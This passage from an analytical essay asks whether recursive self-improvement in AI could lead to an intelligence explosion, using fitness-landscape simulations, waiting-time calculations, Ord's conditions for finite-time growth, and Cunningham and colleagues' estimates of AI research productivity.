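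The table gives the average time agents took to make all their gains. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test, such as a laboratory experiment, takes 100. In the scenarios with approvals, an agent has to wait for permission to test ten of the changes.

| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Always picks the best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 52 | 50 |
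| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Agents at every level of intelligence ended at about the same fitness, after roughly 9 to 12 successful changes, but the more intelligent ones got there faster. The experienced hyperagents showed the same pattern in their longer runs.

The rules of the simulation produce much of this result, so it supports the fifth premise less strongly than it seems to. An agent's intelligence never changes. Luuk argues that the model captures recursive self-improvement "in miniature" because a success can open up new options, but an agent with more options is no better at choosing among them. Agents also test each change only once, so they never retry a change that did harm early on but might help after other choices have changed. They may therefore stop at a design that isn't even a local peak.

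The simulation's most important limitation is that no agent can change several choices at once or accept a loss. Luuk argues that an agent able to cross valleys would gain at most a constant factor in speed, because the landscape fixes the number of successful changes needed. But this holds only if every agent is heading for the same design. The mass producer that changed all three of its practices together reached a higher peak instead of reaching its old one sooner. The simulation therefore shows how much faster a better climber is, but leaves open whether a more capable system would still be limited to single uphill changes.

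Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster and can also rewrite itself. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program runs faster but has no new ways to rewrite code, so the set of designs it can reach never grows. He also suggests that a more complex system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so a system could lose the ability to analyse its own design as it improves.

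When a system learns a new kind of edit, every design gains new neighbours. This may let the system escape a local peak, or it may only move the system to another one.

### How much faster the search would have to become

Greater capability might also help a system by letting it test more designs. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) discusses a simple model of this by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. The paper doesn't present this as a decisive argument against an explosion, since the model only shows what would follow if resistance did rise.

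The long-jump law is one reason ruggedness might rule out an intelligence explosion. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a system can improve only by long jumps, so each improvement halves the share of designs that are better and doubles the number of trials needed to find the next one. Suppose also that each improvement multiplies the trials the system can run per day by m. Each wait for an improvement is then 2/m times as long as the one before, so the waits get shorter only if m is greater than 2. If the first improvement takes a year, the results are as follows.

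| m | Wait for the tenth improvement | Time for ten improvements | Time for endless improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 years | 1,023 years | no limit |
| 1.5 | 13 years | 50 years | no limit |
| 2 | 1 year | 10 years | no limit |
| 3 | 9.5 days | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 17 hours | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Ord describes an earlier calculation by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. Solomonoff assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work, so if the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, as under the long-jump law, every doubling would take two years, and the explosion would become steady exponential growth.

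The true threshold for m is about 2.7, somewhat higher than 2. In Kauffman and Levin's simplified derivation, the wait doubles on average with each improvement, but in the exact theory of records it typically grows about 2.7-fold.

A system with perfect judgement about which design to test next would need only one trial per improvement, so the wait between improvements would stop growing. Each wait would last as long as a single test, and only faster tests could shorten it further. Luuk's model holds the duration of a test fixed, though he acknowledges that a system might invent faster tests.

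An explosion also depends on how much each improvement adds, which is determined by how fitness is distributed among the best designs. If fitness is spread evenly up to a maximum, each improvement closes half the remaining gap. If the distribution has an exponential tail, in which the number of designs halves with every fixed increase in fitness, each improvement adds the same amount. If it has a Pareto tail, in which the number of designs halves with every fixed percentage increase in fitness, each improvement adds the same percentage. In the table, all three searches start at 1 and gain 0.5 from the first improvement.

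| Distribution of fitness | After 1 improvement | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, with a maximum of 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.999 |
| Exponential tail | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Pareto tail | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |

In a large NK landscape where every choice affects every other, fitness values follow a bell curve, so gains shrink more slowly than they would if the values were spread evenly. Starting from an average design, the first improvement adds 0.67 standard deviations and the tenth adds 0.20.

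Ord proves in general that capability goes to infinity in finite time only if the waits between improvements add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. A system with m = 4 and evenly spread fitness makes infinitely many improvements in two years, but its capability never exceeds 2. A system with m = 2 and a Pareto tail is 58 times as capable after ten years and keeps growing, but its capability is finite at every date.

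Which distribution applies depends partly on the unit of measurement. In Ord's example, chess players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so a constant gain in rating is a constant percentage gain in strength. The same search can therefore have an exponential tail on one scale and a Pareto tail on the other. The theorem's conclusion is the same for both, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. The conclusion can change if the score has a maximum. For example, a system's success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, but the average time between its failures goes to infinity as the rate approaches 100. Scores may therefore flatten because of the scale rather than the system.

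### What the available figures imply

Cunningham and colleagues use an economic model instead of a landscape, but their condition is much the same. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In the simplest version of their model, this requires a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency to raise the rate of further discovery by more than 1 per cent. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the equivalent increase is well below 1 per cent.

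If designs twice as efficient are half as common, finding each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Doublings then come faster only if each one more than doubles the effort going into research. The assumption roughly fits the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about twice as much effort as the one before.

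Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimate that each point has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort about 1.5-fold. To keep the waits between doublings from growing, each doubling would have to double research effort, which would require a productivity gain of about 15 per cent per point. The current estimate corresponds to m = 1.5 in the table of waits. If AI were the only input that grew, each doubling of efficiency would take a third longer than the last.

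They describe the 9 per cent as a back-of-the-envelope figure and think the true value has been rising. The evidence they collect on AI's contribution to research also suggests a rise, but much of it comes from the companies' own reports.

| Measure | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' estimate of their productivity gain, in a survey by the evaluation organization METR | 1.4- to 2-fold |
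| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview | about 4-fold |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8-fold |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding agents, over six months | 100-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the productivity gains hard to interpret. An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and a share that rose a hundredfold must have started very small. The condition depends on how much the next point of capability adds, which none of these figures measures directly.

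The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, counting every stage of development and not just initial training. If research effort still grew threefold, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the current 9 per cent already exceeds. With progress of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18 per cent. The tenfold figure may not be comparable with the other inputs, and research effort may also have grown faster than threefold now that AI does more of the work. Whether the loop appears strong enough therefore depends heavily on which estimates one picks.

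Algorithmic efficiency in AI has risen steadily. If research had been stuck on a local peak, efficiency would have stopped rising however much effort went into it, so this is evidence against low peaks in the region researchers have searched so far. But Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has depended on growth in computing power. A larger computing budget can make more designs worthwhile, so past progress doesn't show how far a system could improve itself on fixed hardware.

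### How short a round of improvement can get

Even a system that never got stuck would need time to produce each improved version. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that capability can't go to infinity in finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. In the illustration with m = 4, the tenth wait was 17 hours, and the twentieth would be about a minute. Few changes to a large AI system could be made and tested that fast.

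Generation times differ between the parts of an AI system. Redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making technology takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes, because a fixed model rewriting its own scaffold improves only a small part of the system.

If the generation time has a minimum, growth depends on how much each round adds. A fixed amount per round gives steady growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. Ord thinks exponential growth is quite plausible and describes how an explosion might then unfold: capability first grows at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off at some ceiling. On a rugged landscape, that ceiling might be a local peak,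 and growth would level off sooner.

Ord concludes that growth measured over a limited period is evidence about whether an explosion will happen but can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after might look like the start of a run to infinity, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on its whole future course, so weak growth over one period can be made up later. Likewise, a long run of gains doesn't show that there is no local peak ahead, and a plateau doesn't show that the system will never leave it.

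Ord also points out that progress can be rapid without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade. A local peak would eventually stop this progress, but it wouldn't slow it early on, while improvements are still easy to find.
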